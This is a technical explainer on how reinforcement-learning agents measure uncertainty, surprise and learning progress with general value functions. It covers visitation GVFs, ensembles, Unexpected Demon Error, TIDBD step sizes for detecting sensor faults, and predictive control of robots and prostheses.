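Sherstan and colleagues chose GVFs over confidence intervals and ensembles because an agent can update GVFs at every step, using computation that grows linearly with the number of features. The agent can also use the GVFs' outputs as features.

In the paper's example, a robot moves around a three-by-three grid and predicts the hue of the wall in each of four directions. It observes a wall's hue only when it drives into that wall. The hue of the upper wall varies widely, while the other walls vary little or not at all. The robot moves at random, but more often up and left, and it keeps a separate entry for each cell and direction.

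The visitation estimates start at 0 and rise towards the upper left. The error estimates start high and fall where the robot has learned to predict the hue. In the upper-left corner, the robot has often driven into both walls. Its error is low for the left wall, so it can trust that prediction. The error stays high for the upper wall, so Sherstan and colleagues conclude that the robot should not trust that prediction despite the many visits.

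The upper wall, however, resembles state A. After many visits the robot may know the wall's average hue quite well, so it should distrust its prediction only if it needs to know the next hue.

*Introspective Agents* is a position paper that uses the grid only as an illustration. It does not compare the measures with alternatives or test whether a robot that used them would make better decisions.

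### Why a constant cumulant tracks visits

A constant cumulant measures visitation because each visit moves the estimate closer to a known value, though the paper doesn't explain this. If the cumulant is 1 and γ is 0, the correct value is 1 in every state, so the gap between the estimate and 1 shows how little the agent has trained its estimate there. With α = 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0 reaches 0.1 after one visit, 0.65 after 10 and 0.995 after 50. State B, with four visits, has an estimate of 0.34, while state A's is almost 1.

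This measure can't distinguish 50 visits to a state from 5,000. It also never falls, so if someone replaces the carpet with a wood floor, the states the robot knew well on carpet still count as familiar.

With γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10 in every state, and each state's estimate also depends on the next state's estimate. A first visit raises a state's estimate to 0.1 if the next state's estimate is 0, but to 1 if the next state's estimate is 10. The gap between the estimate and the correct value now reflects how well the agent has trained its estimates for that state and the states that follow it.

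The constant-cumulant GVF should have the same target policy as the GVF it monitors. Suppose a robot has reached a doorway 100 times and turned left every time. Those visits don't update a prediction about driving through the doorway, because their importance weights are 0. With the same target policy, the visitation estimate correctly stays unchanged too.

### Signed and squared errors

Sherstan and colleagues describe the error measure as a prediction of the TD error, but their illustration uses the squared TD error. The difference matters because a correct estimate of 0 in state A produces errors of +1 and −1, which average to 0, the same average as in a state where nothing is random. A GVF that predicts signed errors can reveal that an estimate is too high or too low on average, but Bennett's analysis showed that learning eventually removes every such mistake that the features can reveal.

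Squared errors can't cancel, but they combine randomness with mistakes, just as the variance estimate does when the value estimate is wrong.

Starting the squared-error estimate at a high value partly protects the agent from overconfidence in states like B. If the estimate starts at 1 and α = 0.1, four errors of 0 lower it only to 0.66. The table shows each measure's value for the two states with these settings.

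| Measure | State A, 1,000 returns | State B, 4 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Measured variance | 1 | 0 |
| Signed TD error | About 0 | 0 |
| Squared TD error, starting at 1 | About 1 | 0.66 |
| Visitation, starting at 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Only visitation ranks the states correctly by how much the agent knows about them.

### How shared features blur the measures

The grid has a separate entry for each cell and direction, but most robots have to share features between states. Suppose state X activates features 1 and 2, state Y activates features 2 and 3, and the robot only visits X. With a cumulant of 1 and γ = 0, the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The visitation estimate for Y is 0.5, even though the robot has never been there.

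A value of 0.5 may be reasonable if what the robot learned in X also holds in Y, but the measure can't show whether it does. In the extreme case, where the only feature is a bias bit that is always 1, 50 steps anywhere make every state look familiar.

Sharing features also makes the squared error estimates less accurate. If a noisy state and a quiet one have the same features and the robot visits them equally often, both get the average of their squared errors. Predictions then look less reliable than they are in the quiet state and more reliable than they are in the noisy one.

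### Confidence intervals for values

An interval estimate gives a range that should contain the correct value with a stated probability. The *statistical bootstrap*, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in TD learning, is one way to compute it. From n recorded returns, the agent draws n at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

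This works well for A but fails for B, because resampling four zeros produces only zeros, so the interval has no width. More generally, *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) states that the method assumes the resampled estimates vary as real ones would, which may be false for a small sample. The method has still worked well in practice, and researchers consider it safe enough for high-risk medical predictions.

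For a linear GVF, the agent can apply the same idea to the weights. *Online Bootstrap Inference For Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes a value from each of many bootstrapped sets of weights and forms the interval from either the percentiles or the standard deviation of those values. For data from another policy, Kostrikov and Nachum showed in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) that bootstrap intervals are correct if there is enough data and it covers the target policy's behaviour well enough. They note that these conditions often fail in practice and propose ways to reduce the resulting errors.

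Another option is to use the known range of the returns. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a 95% interval that extends this far on each side of the average:

√(2uL/n) + 3RL/n

where R is the width of the range and L is ln(3/0.05), or about 4.1. The second term remains even if the measured variance is 0. If returns can't fall outside −1 to +1, then R = 2, and the interval extends 0.12 on each side for A and 6.1 for B. The interval for B is wider than the entire range, so four zeros have ruled out nothing at this level of confidence.

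*High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) uses this inequality to bound the error of a learned value function. The method needs sampled returns from the states being evaluated, which are easy to collect in a simulator but not on a robot that may never revisit the same state.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of learners that predict the same quantity but start from different weights and usually learn from different parts of the data. The disagreement between their predictions serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The predictions should differ where data is scarce, because they still depend on the starting weights, and become more alike as the learners get more data.

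Suppose the learners' initial estimates have a standard deviation of 1, each learner has a 50% chance of using any given return, and the step size α is constant at 0.1. After B's four returns, the standard deviation is still about 0.82. In A it has fallen to about 0.16, and the constant step size keeps it there. The ensemble's estimates therefore correctly differ more in B, where the learners have less experience, although the returns vary only in A.

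*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the spread of an ensemble's action values *epistemic*. It treats this spread as a set of plausible values when an agent must learn from a fixed recording.

An agent with a world model can instead measure disagreement about what will happen next. *EUBRL* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible models and defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement within it. One version takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Suppose two models are equally likely, and one gives a 100% chance that a robot will slip left while the other gives a 100% chance that it will slip right. The average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit. Each model's own entropy is 0, so the whole bit is epistemic. If both models predict 50–50, the average is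 still 50–50, but each model's own entropy is also one bit, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Agreement can be misleading, because learners with the same features can make the same mistake. If they also start from identical weights, they may never disagree, however little experience they have learned from.

### Uncertainty passed back from later states

A TD estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so visiting a state many times isn't enough to make its own estimate certain. If a robot has visited a doorway many times but has only four sampled returns from the room beyond, its prediction about driving through the doorway is still uncertain because its estimate for the room is uncertain.

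The agent can calculate this with a relation like the one for the variance of the return:

uncertainty of v(s) = local uncertainty + γ² × average uncertainty of v(s′)

Here uncertainty means the variance of the estimate, not of the return. The local part replaces δ² as the cumulant, and it shrinks as the agent gains experience. Suppose the local part is 0.001 at the doorway and 0.25 in the room, γ is 0.9, and nothing follows the room. The doorway's total is then 0.001 + 0.9² × 0.25, or about 0.20. Its square root is about 0.45, compared with 0.03 from the local part alone. O'Donoghue and colleagues introduced an equation of this kind, the uncertainty Bellman equation, in 2018.

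The equation requires a sound estimate of the local part. An agent that uses a table can get this estimate from counts, but one that uses shared features faces the difficulties described earlier.

### Total error minus random error

Instead of measuring epistemic uncertainty directly, an agent can estimate the total and subtract the random part. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, adopted this definition from earlier work by Lahlou and colleagues:

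- total uncertainty is the average squared difference between the learning target and the estimate
- aleatoric uncertainty is what that average would be for the best possible estimate
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part

If the estimate for A is 0.5, the errors are 0.5 and −1.5, and their mean square, the total uncertainty, is 1.25. The aleatoric part is 1, which leaves an epistemic part of 0.25. This is the squared difference between the estimate and the best possible estimate, 0. In general the agent doesn't know the best possible estimate, so it has to approximate both parts.

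Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used an ensemble of ten predictors, each of which learns quantiles of the return. They average the ten distributions quantile by quantile and take the variance of the result as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which comes from random outcomes. If one predictor gives returns of 0 and 2 with equal chance, and another gives 4 and 6, the averaged returns are 2 and 4, which have a variance of 1. The predictors also disagree about each quantile, with a variance of 4. The researchers add the squared distance between the target and the ensemble's mean to this disagreement, so that an ensemble whose members agree on a wrong answer still counts as uncertain.

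However, a single target is noisy, so the squared distance to it is also noisy, and the subtraction doesn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The way the agent uses the result partly makes up for this.

The application is *experience replay*, in which an agent stores past transitions and learns from them again. The standard method replays transitions with large TD errors more often, which favours noisy ones even when there is nothing left to learn. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead set the priority to

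½ ln(1 + epistemic/aleatoric)

which is how much one observation would reduce uncertainty about a mean if everything followed normal curves. With an epistemic part of 1, the priority is 0.35 if the aleatoric part is 1, and 0.11 if it is 4. Once the agent has learned a state well, noise makes up most of both parts, so the ratio stays near 1 on average and noisy states get no extra attention.

The first test used five slot machines with the same average payout, each noisier than the last. Prioritising by TD error replayed the noisiest machine too often. The new method ended with lower error, nearly as low as when prioritising by each estimate's true error. It also beat prioritising by visit counts, because a noisy machine takes more visits to estimate equally well.

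On 57 Atari video games, the new priority gave a higher median score than several alternatives. In the most informative comparison, which kept the same ensemble and changed only the priority, it beat TD error, epistemic uncertainty alone and uniform replay. It did worse on a few games, including Breakout. Each game had only three training runs, and the researchers tuned some settings for their own method on five of the games. The results show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can improve learning, but game scores don't show whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

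Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also point out a weakness in the definition. If a network can't represent the correct values, even its best estimate has some error, and the definition counts this error as epistemic although more data won't remove it.

### Deep epistemic value functions

Neural networks make the problem harder because their estimates in unfamiliar states depend on how they happen to generalise. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) studied ensembles in which each member adds a fixed random function, g, to the output of a trainable network. Training should cancel g where there is data, but elsewhere the members' random functions remain, so their predictions disagree.

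They found that ordinary TD learning interferes with this. The trainable network has to learn from the signal

r + γg(s′) − g(s)

With no reward, γ = 0.9, g(s) = 2 and g(s′) = −1, this signal is −2.9, which is unrelated to the task. The random functions act as noise in the reward, and bootstrapping spreads this noise to other states. In a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, TD learning gave nearly the same uncertainty for states the agent visited often and states it rarely visited.

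Their remedy, Temporal Uncertainty Difference (TUD) learning, divides the work among three networks:

- a base network learns the mean value from the reward by ordinary TD
- a corrector learns to output −g in the states the agent visits
- a third network learns how much uncancelled g lies ahead, and so passes uncertainty back from later states

The corrector works on the same principle as the constant cumulant. The right answer is known and free of noise, so the remaining gap between the prediction and that answer shows how little training a state has had. A random function is a better target than a constant because a network can't easily guess its value in states it has never seen. Diaz-Bone and colleagues passed back the absolute size of the gap when they used the method to guide exploration, because it gave a more stable signal than the signed gap.

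To test the uncertainty estimates, the researchers froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks, for two million steps. They measured the error in the predictions against the average of 16 simulated returns from each test state. They then checked whether uncertainty was higher in unfamiliar states and whether it rose with the error. On the pole task, TUD did better than ordinary TD on both measures for every type of random function they tried. On a running robot, it did so only with the smoother functions. Each result is an average of three training runs.

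A separate test used eight standard regression datasets, with no value learning. The researchers withheld the middle third of the data along one input. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the model gives higher uncertainty to a withheld case it predicted badly than to a familiar case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correlation measures how closely uncertainty follows the size of the error.

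| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ensemble with ordinary random networks as g | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Ensemble with the new random functions, sharply varying | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Ensemble with the new random functions, smoother | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The new functions detected unfamiliar cases best, but the plain ensemble best indicated how large an error would be. An agent might therefore need different methods for detecting where it lacks experience and for estimating how large its errors will be.

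Neither test shows that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% intervals contain the correct value 90% of the time. Diaz-Bone and colleagues say that their uncertainty bands are not calibrated confidence intervals, and that both TD and TUD predicted values poorly in some unfamiliar states. An agent can use TUD to detect that it is in an unfamiliar state, but can't rely on it to estimate how far off its prediction may be.

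### Confidence in language-model agents

The internal activations of agents built on language models may also indicate their chances of success. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained two kinds of simple classifier to predict from these activations whether a model would complete a coding task. In each of the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, at least one of the two separated successes from failures more accurately than methods based on the model's output, though neither did so every time. The better classifier's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84. But in six of the nine combinations, an output-based method's stated probabilities were closer than the classifiers' to the actual success rates. One such method had an average gap of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, so it matched the overall success rate but barely separated successes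 from failures. Unlike the GVF measures, the classifiers need examples labelled as successes or failures, and their single probability doesn't separate bad luck from lack of knowledge.

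## Detecting surprise, sensor faults and learning progress

A prediction that an agent has learned well can suddenly become inaccurate, for example because someone puts a load on the robot or one of its sensors fails. To detect this, the agent needs a signal that stays low under ordinary noise but rises quickly when its TD errors become mostly positive or mostly negative. A single large TD error isn't enough, because random outcomes also produce large errors. The visitation estimate can't be used either, because it never falls.

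### Unexpected Demon Error

White proposed a measure called Unexpected Demon Error (UDE) for this purpose. It compares the recent average of a demon's TD errors with their usual spread:

UDE = | δ̄ / (√var(δ) + ε) |

Here δ̄ is a moving average of the TD error δ, var(δ) is the variance of all the demon's TD errors so far, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. White set the averaging constant β₀ to ten times the demon's step size α, so the average responds to a change before the demon has learned it.

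When the predictions are right on average, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and UDE stays low. Dividing by the spread removes the units, so an agent can compare a demon that predicts temperature with one that predicts motor current. The computation takes only a few operations per demon, however many features the demon has.

Suppose a demon predicts the next reading of a sensor, with γ = 0 and a single feature that is always 1. The reading has averaged 10 for a long time, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Let α = 0.01, so β₀ = 0.1. The table compares a single reading of 15 with a lasting rise in the average from 10 to 12. It leaves out the noise and holds var(δ) at 1.

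| Steps since the change began | UDE after one freak reading | UDE after a lasting rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The freak reading causes a larger first error, but its effect on the moving average soon fades. The lasting rise causes a series of positive errors, so UDE climbs until the demon has learned enough of the new average to reduce them.

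Random noise can raise UDE, so *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* goes too far in stating that neither learning errors nor random noise factor into it. In this example, noise alone gives the moving average a standard deviation of 0.23, so UDE would be above 0.2 about 38% of the time even with nothing wrong. A threshold of 1 would almost never give a false alarm and would still detect the lasting rise after about seven steps. The right threshold therefore depends on β₀.

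Large errors early in learning also reduce a demon's later surprise values, because var(δ) covers its whole history. If the first 1,000 of 10,000 errors had a standard deviation of 10 and the rest had a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation would be 3.3. The same rise in the sensor's average would then produce a peak of about 0.48 instead of 1.57.

UDE can miss some faults. If the sensor's average drifts by 0.001 per step, the demon follows it with a constant lag of 0.1, so UDE stays at about 0.1, apart from noise. After 10,000 steps the sensor is off by 10, but UDE still doesn't indicate a fault. A doubling of the sensor's noise is also hard to detect if the average stays the same, because the errors still cancel.

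The features can cause false alarms. If they don't distinguish one corner of a room from the rest, the demon's predictions may be too low every time the agent visits that corner. Each visit then produces a run of positive errors and raises UDE, although nothing in the room has changed.

### Surprise and learning progress

White measured learning progress with RUPEE, which estimates how far a GVF is from the best its features allow. UDE is an unreliable measure of this because a demon can have a high UDE with little left to learn, and a new demon with very noisy errors may have a modest UDE for hours while its predictions slowly improve.

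RUPEE can also register a sudden change. White ran 245 demons on a log of robot data and reversed the sign of all their weights halfway through. Average RUPEE and the measured prediction error both jumped, then fell in a similar way. But RUPEE is in the units of the cumulant, so White had to rescale all the sensors to the same range before averaging across demons. UDE needs no rescaling, which makes it easier to use to detect sudden changes across a large collection of demons.

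### A light and a five-pound load

White first computed UDE from the wall-following robot's log, for the prediction of one light sensor over 8 seconds. After more than an hour of learning, the prediction was accurate and UDE was low. Then the robot stalled in front of the light, which saturated the sensor. The prediction had already started to fall, as it normally did when the robot was about to drive past the light. UDE rose sharply and stayed high until the prediction began to match the robot's new situation.

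For a live test, White ran two demons on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The forward demon predicted how many steps the robot could drive forward before bumping into something, within a limited horizon. The rotation demon predicted how much current the robot would draw from its battery if it kept rotating. The robot normally switched between the two movements, but if either demon's UDE was above 0.2 when it next chose a movement, it favoured the policy of the demon with the higher UDE.

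The robot learned for four to six minutes, until both UDEs had fallen substantially. The need to wait is further evidence that errors from learning affect the measure. After about two more minutes, White paused the robot and put a five-pound load on its back. The load increased the battery current but was too light to stop the wheels from reaching their set speeds.

The rotation demon's UDE rose sharply the first time the robot rotated with the load, while the forward demon's UDE hardly changed. The robot kept rotating until the rotation demon's UDE fell below 0.2, which happened faster than during the initial learning. Later the same change pushed the UDE above the threshold a second time, because the battery current had reached a level for which the demon had not yet relearned its prediction.

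The timing shows that detection depends on what the robot does. The load was present as soon as the robot resumed, but the battery prediction was about rotating, so the robot had to rotate to detect the error. An agent with thousands of off-policy predictions will often not detect that some of them have failed.

White repeated the experiment several times with different lighting and camera positions, but plotted only one run and chose the 0.2 threshold by trial and error. The experiment shows that UDE can identify the affected prediction on a real robot, but not how often it would raise a false alarm over weeks of ordinary use.

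### Predicting surprise

UDE is a number that the agent computes at every step, so it can serve as the cumulant of another GVF:

v(s) = E[UDE₁ + γUDE₂ + γ²UDE₃ + …]

An agent can predict that it will be surprised without being able to predict the event that surprises it, because the two predictions can be about different things and look ahead over different periods. For example, you may expect several interruptions this afternoon without knowing who will interrupt you or when.

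Günther, Kearney and colleagues tried this on the Modular Prosthetic Limb, a robotic arm with 26 joints designed for people with amputations. Their paper, *Predictions, Surprise, and Predictions of Surprise in General Value Function Architectures*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Fall Symposium on Reasoning and Learning in Real-World Systems*, edited by Wray, Shah and colleagues (2018). Pilarski, Sherstan and colleagues had earlier run about 18,000 GVFs on the same arm's data and set a target of a billion predictions a second, in *Steps Towards Knowledgeable Neuroprostheses* (2016).

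The arm reports its sensor readings in packets of 3,520 bits. In the 2018 experiment, a first layer of 3,520 GVFs predicted the next value of each bit, and the agent computed a UDE for each prediction. A second layer of 3,520 GVFs took the first layer's predictions as input and predicted the UDEs with γ = 0.999, an average of 1,000 steps or nearly four minutes ahead.

The arm rested for two minutes. An experimenter then pushed it about once a minute, always in a similar way, for a total of 21 pushes in 20 minutes. The arm returned to its resting position by itself after each push. Günther, Kearney and colleagues report that the surprise signal jumped with each push, and that the agent could learn to anticipate the pattern.

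The pushes were about 260 steps apart. As a simplification, suppose that each push adds 1 to the total UDE and that UDE is 0 in between. A prediction that correctly anticipates the pushes would then be about 4.4 just before a push and 3.4 just after it, and would climb back over the following minute. The second layer can reproduce this climb only if its inputs differ between the start and the end of that minute. While the arm is at rest, they differ little, apart from slow changes in its temperature readings. If the inputs never changed between pushes, the best constant prediction would be about 3.8, from which the agent could tell that surprises are frequent but not that one is imminent.

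Predictions of surprise also have targets that change over time. As the first layer learns, its errors shrink, and each push adds to the variance that UDE divides by. The same push can therefore produce a smaller UDE later, even if the pattern of pushes stays the same.

### A step size for each feature

Another signal comes from the step size α, which engineers usually choose once for each demon and keep fixed. Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (TIDBD) instead gives each feature its own step size and adjusts it during learning. Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues developed TIDBD from a method Sutton published in 1992.

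For each feature i, TIDBD stores the logarithm of the step size, bᵢ, and a fading record of recent changes to the weight, dᵢ. A constant θ sets how fast the step sizes themselves change. Leaving aside two safeguards, the update is:

1. δ = c + γv(s′) − v(s)
2. bᵢ ← bᵢ + θδ[xᵢ(s) − γxᵢ(s′)]dᵢ
3. αᵢ = exp(bᵢ)
4. eᵢ ← γλeᵢ + xᵢ(s)
5. wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδeᵢ
6. dᵢ ← dᵢ · max(1 − αᵢeᵢ[xᵢ(s) − γxᵢ(s′)], 0) + αᵢδeᵢ

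Lines 1, 4 and 5 are ordinary TD(λ), except that each feature has its own step size αᵢ. Line 2 compares the current error with the recent changes to the weight. If the weight has been rising and the error would raise it further, the earlier steps were too small, so bᵢ increases. If the error would lower it instead, the earlier steps were too large, so bᵢ decreases. Line 3 converts bᵢ into a step size that is always positive. Line 6 adds the latest change to the record of recent changes and shrinks the contribution of older ones.

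For example, take a feature that is always 1, with γ = 0, λ = 0, θ = 1 and an initial step size of 0.1. A first error of +1 raises the weight by 0.1, so dᵢ = 0.1. If the second error is also +1, bᵢ rises by 0.1 and the step size becomes 0.1 × exp(0.1), or about 0.111. If the second error is −1, the step size falls to about 0.090.

The first safeguard divides the change in line 2 by a running measure of how large such changes have been, so that one extreme reading can't change the step sizes too much. The second reduces all the step sizes if together they would overshoot the target.

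A useless feature should end up with a small step size because its correct weight is 0. Whenever noise pushes the weight away from 0, later errors tend to push it back. The corrections therefore oppose each other on average, and the step size shrinks.

Step sizes alone are a weak measure of a feature's relevance. A small step size can mean that the feature is irrelevant or that the agent has finished learning about it, since a useful feature's step size also shrinks once its weight has settled at the right value. The measure that Kearney, Koop and Pilarski used in their Minecraft study avoids this ambiguity by also taking the weights into account, because a useless feature's weight is close to 0. A large step size is ambiguous too, since it may belong to an informative feature whose weight has to keep changing or to a poor one whose weight keeps changing because it can't represent the signal.

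### TIDBD on the robotic arm

In *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta…*, Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019) tested TIDBD on recordings from the same prosthetic arm. They learned 108 predictions, one for each sensor reading, with γ = 0.9, a horizon of about 2.65 seconds. To make features, they scattered 30,000 random points through the space of possible readings and activated the 960 nearest to the current readings. The arm alternated between five minutes of rest and five minutes of programmed movement, for 30 minutes in total.

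The comparison method was ordinary TD learning with a fixed step size for each prediction, chosen by trying 11 values on the same recording. Averaged over the six periods and 30 trials, TIDBD's error was about 2% higher than ordinary TD's. TIDBD did better in the first rest period and slightly worse in the other five. This is a good result for TIDBD, because the team had already tuned the fixed step sizes to that recording. Ordinary TD did far worse with poorly chosen step sizes, whereas TIDBD was much less sensitive to its starting values.

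TIDBD needed 3.24 million step sizes and increased the time to update all the predictions from 0.025 to 0.28 seconds. Günther and colleagues consider nearly four updates a second fast enough for a prosthetic limb, but the steps in their recording were only 0.265 seconds apart, so the program would have fallen slightly behind if it had learned live.

### Stuck and broken sensors

The team then simulated two kinds of fault in the four elbow sensors. They imitated stuck sensors by replacing the readings with a constant plus a little noise, and broken sensors by replacing the readings with noise that varied widely around zero. The two faults changed the step sizes in opposite directions.

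When all sensors worked, every step size started at 0.00104 and ended between 0.00008 and 0.00255. When the elbow sensors were stuck, the largest step size reached about 0.005, twice the normal maximum. When they were broken and output wild noise, the average step size for the elbow predictions fell to 0.00037, compared with 0.00065 when the sensors worked. A jump in step sizes was therefore a sign of a stuck sensor in this experiment, but not of a noisy one.

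The decrease agrees with the theory, since the features don't help predict pure noise. The increase surprised Günther and colleagues, who would have expected smaller steps for a nearly constant signal too, because it contains little to learn. They suggest that the slight noise kept activating different features while the predicted signal hardly changed, so TIDBD spread the same prediction over many more weights and had fewer chances to correct each one.

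If that is right, the jump depends on both the fault and the features, so the same stuck sensor might produce no jump with other features. An engineer would have to record the effect of each fault on a particular robot before using step sizes as an alarm.

The step sizes only roughly indicated where the fault was. Each feature depended on all 108 readings, so the researchers couldn't match a step size to a single input sensor and could only group step sizes by the sensor each prediction was about. When sensors were stuck, step sizes also rose for predictions about the 104 working sensors. The contrast was clearer when sensors were broken, as step sizes fell by an average of 43% for the elbow predictions and 22% for the others.

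TIDBD limited the damage from the broken sensors. For the 104 working sensors, the error of ordinary TD was about 2.6 times that of TIDBD. Both errors were still more than 400 times as large as when the elbow sensors worked, so small step sizes were not enough to stop the noise from affecting the predictions. The error measure exaggerates the problem because it divides each error by the return, which makes errors look very large when the return is close to zero.

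Günther and colleagues compared the distributions of step sizes at the end of separate runs with and without faults. They did not test a rule for detecting sensor failures during operation, so the experiment gives no detection time or false-alarm rate. They also did not test whether new movements or surroundings would raise the step sizes in the same way.

### From a signal to a cause

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* treats UDE as an agent's assessment of surprise and learned step sizes as its assessment of which inputs explain a prediction. Both can help identify what changed. In White's experiment, the two UDEs showed that the battery prediction had failed and the distance prediction had not, which is more informative than a general drop in performance.

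Neither signal shows what caused it to change. The rotation demon's UDE could have risen in the same way if the battery had weakened, a wheel had stiffened or the robot had moved onto thick carpet. White knew the cause was a load because White had added it. Similarly, Günther and colleagues could interpret the opposite changes in step sizes because they had chosen the faults.

More demons can narrow down the possible causes. If thick carpet had slowed the robot, the forward demon's UDE should have risen too. If demons also predicted wheel speed, tilt and battery voltage, different causes might produce recognisably different patterns of surprise. But a person or the agent would still have to learn which pattern goes with which cause from past cases where the cause was known. The failure-mode GVFs of Yan and colleagues also need that kind of information.

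An agent can respond to some changes without knowing their cause. The Create rotated until its prediction was accurate again, which was a sensible response to a heavier load but would have drained a failing battery further.

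## How predictions and their certainty enter decisions

White's robot changed its behaviour when its surprise crossed a threshold. An agent can use predictions the same way, giving a fixed response whenever one crosses a threshold. It can also include its predictions in its description of the situation and learn how to act from that description. Considering how certain the predictions are may help in both cases.

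### Fixed responses to predictions

Pavlov's dogs salivated automatically when he fed them. After hearing a bell before each meal, they began to salivate at the bell. Similarly, in *Pavlovian control*, a designer sets the machine's response in advance, and the machine learns the prediction that triggers it. For example, a mobile robot can switch off its motor when it predicts that the motor will stall.

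Dalrymple, Roszko and colleagues used this method to make eight anaesthetised cats walk (*Pavlovian Control of Intraspinal Microstimulation to Produce Over-Ground Walking*, 2019). To imitate an injury that paralyses one hind leg, a person moved one hind leg by hand, as the healthy leg, and electrical pulses through fine wires in the spinal cord moved the other. A sling on a cart supported the cat. The controller had to keep the two legs in opposite phases of the walking cycle. It also had to act early, because the stimulated leg took about 200 milliseconds to respond.

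Dalrymple's thesis, *Machine Learning to Characterize Motor Patterns and Restore Walking after Neural Injury*, describes how the controller worked. Every 40 milliseconds it updated three GVFs about the leg that the person was moving:

- the force of the foot on the ground (γ = 0.71, a horizon of 138 milliseconds)
- the foot's speed of rotation (γ = 0.75, 160 milliseconds)
- "unloading", which is 12.5% of the cat's weight minus the force on the ground (γ = 0.9, 400 milliseconds)

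When a prediction crossed its threshold in the right direction, the controller moved the stimulated leg to the next of four phases. If no prediction triggered the change, the raw sensor readings still could.

The alternative controller used thresholds on the raw readings alone. It missed 680 of 3,645 steps, or 18.7%, mainly because four people took turns moving the leg and each moved it differently. With thresholds set for one person, it could miss more than 40% of the steps when another took over. The predictive controller needed no retuning between people or cats. Even with no prior learning, it made correct transitions within four steps, and it recovered when someone deliberately shook the leg or let it slip.

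This is good evidence that a simple response to learned predictions can work on a living body. It is weaker evidence that prediction itself made the difference, because the predictive controller also used more sensor signals and had the raw readings as a back-up. The controller did not use certainty, so a prediction from the first step could trigger a response as easily as one from the hundredth.

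### Predictions as part of the agent's state

Fixed responses suit tasks where the designer knows the right reaction. Otherwise, the agent can learn a policy that takes its predictions as inputs. A robot learning to drive, for instance, could predict its distance from the centre of the lane over several horizons and learn to steer from those predictions instead of from thousands of camera pixels.

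Predictions can also serve as memory. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a large room, and its camera shows only white because the coloured walls are out of range. The robot predicts whether it would reach a red wall by driving straight ahead (currently 0) or by first turning left (currently 1). If it turns left, its prediction for driving ahead should become 1, which it can copy from the old prediction for turning left. The updated prediction indicates that the robot is facing the red wall, although the camera still shows only white.

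*Temporal-difference networks*, which Sutton and Tanner introduced in 2004, work this way. At each step, the network computes a new list of predictions v′ from the old list v, the action a and the new observation o′:

v′ = f(v, a, o′)

*General Value Function Networks* (Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to GVFs with any policy, cumulant and discount. Each number in the network's state is a GVF, and TD learning trains it towards its cumulant plus its discounted next value.

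An ordinary recurrent neural network also computes its new state from the old one, but the numbers in that state have no assigned meaning. The network learns from errors in its final output, which training must trace back through the earlier states that contributed to them. Training usually goes back only a fixed number of steps, so the network may miss connections that span more steps. In a GVF network, each part of the state also has its own target at every step, so tracing errors back should matter less.

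Schlegel and colleagues tested this in Compass World, a grid where the agent sees only the colour directly in front of it. Most cells look white, and the task is to predict which of five colours the agent would reach by driving ahead. A network of 40 GVFs reached almost perfect accuracy even when training traced errors back only one step. Ordinary recurrent networks matched it only when training traced errors further back. Giving an ordinary network the same GVFs as extra learning tasks helped less than using them as its state.

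When training traced errors back only a few steps, the GVF network also forecast two artificial time series 12 steps ahead much more accurately than the ordinary network. But on one of the series, the ordinary network was more accurate when training traced errors back at least eight steps. Requiring the state to consist of predictions can therefore make learning easier but limit how accurate the network eventually becomes.

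The choice of predictions mattered a great deal in Compass World:

- When the GVFs no longer stopped at a wall, their values could reach about 100, and the network did clearly worse.
- When the state contained only the five predictions the task asked for, it held enough information in principle, but the network learned them too slowly for them to be useful as a state.
- A hand-designed set of GVFs reached a lower error than the standard set.
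- Predictions of the exact observation one to eight steps ahead did very poorly.

Predictions about other predictions can also fail if they form a loop. Suppose two GVFs have γ = 0.95, and each uses the other's next value as its cumulant. If both values start at 1, the first update raises them to 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95, the second to about 3.8, and they keep growing. Schlegel and colleagues' proof that the correct values exist therefore excludes loops.

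All these experiments tested predictions, but there is some evidence that GVFs also help an agent choose actions. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Schaul and Ring, in which GVFs made a better state for earning reward than an older kind of prediction did. Nath and colleagues' object-based agent, which used GVFs as inputs, also earned more reward than a standard agent when objects changed places.

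### Adding certainty to the choice

The simplest way to use certainty is to add it to the policy's inputs, as *Introspective Agents* proposed. With the two batteries that last 100 steps on average, one steady and one erratic, a policy that receives only the mean has to treat them alike. If it also receives the variance, it can learn to return to the charger earlier with the erratic battery. The designer doesn't have to specify how much earlier, but the agent may have to run out of power a few times to learn it.

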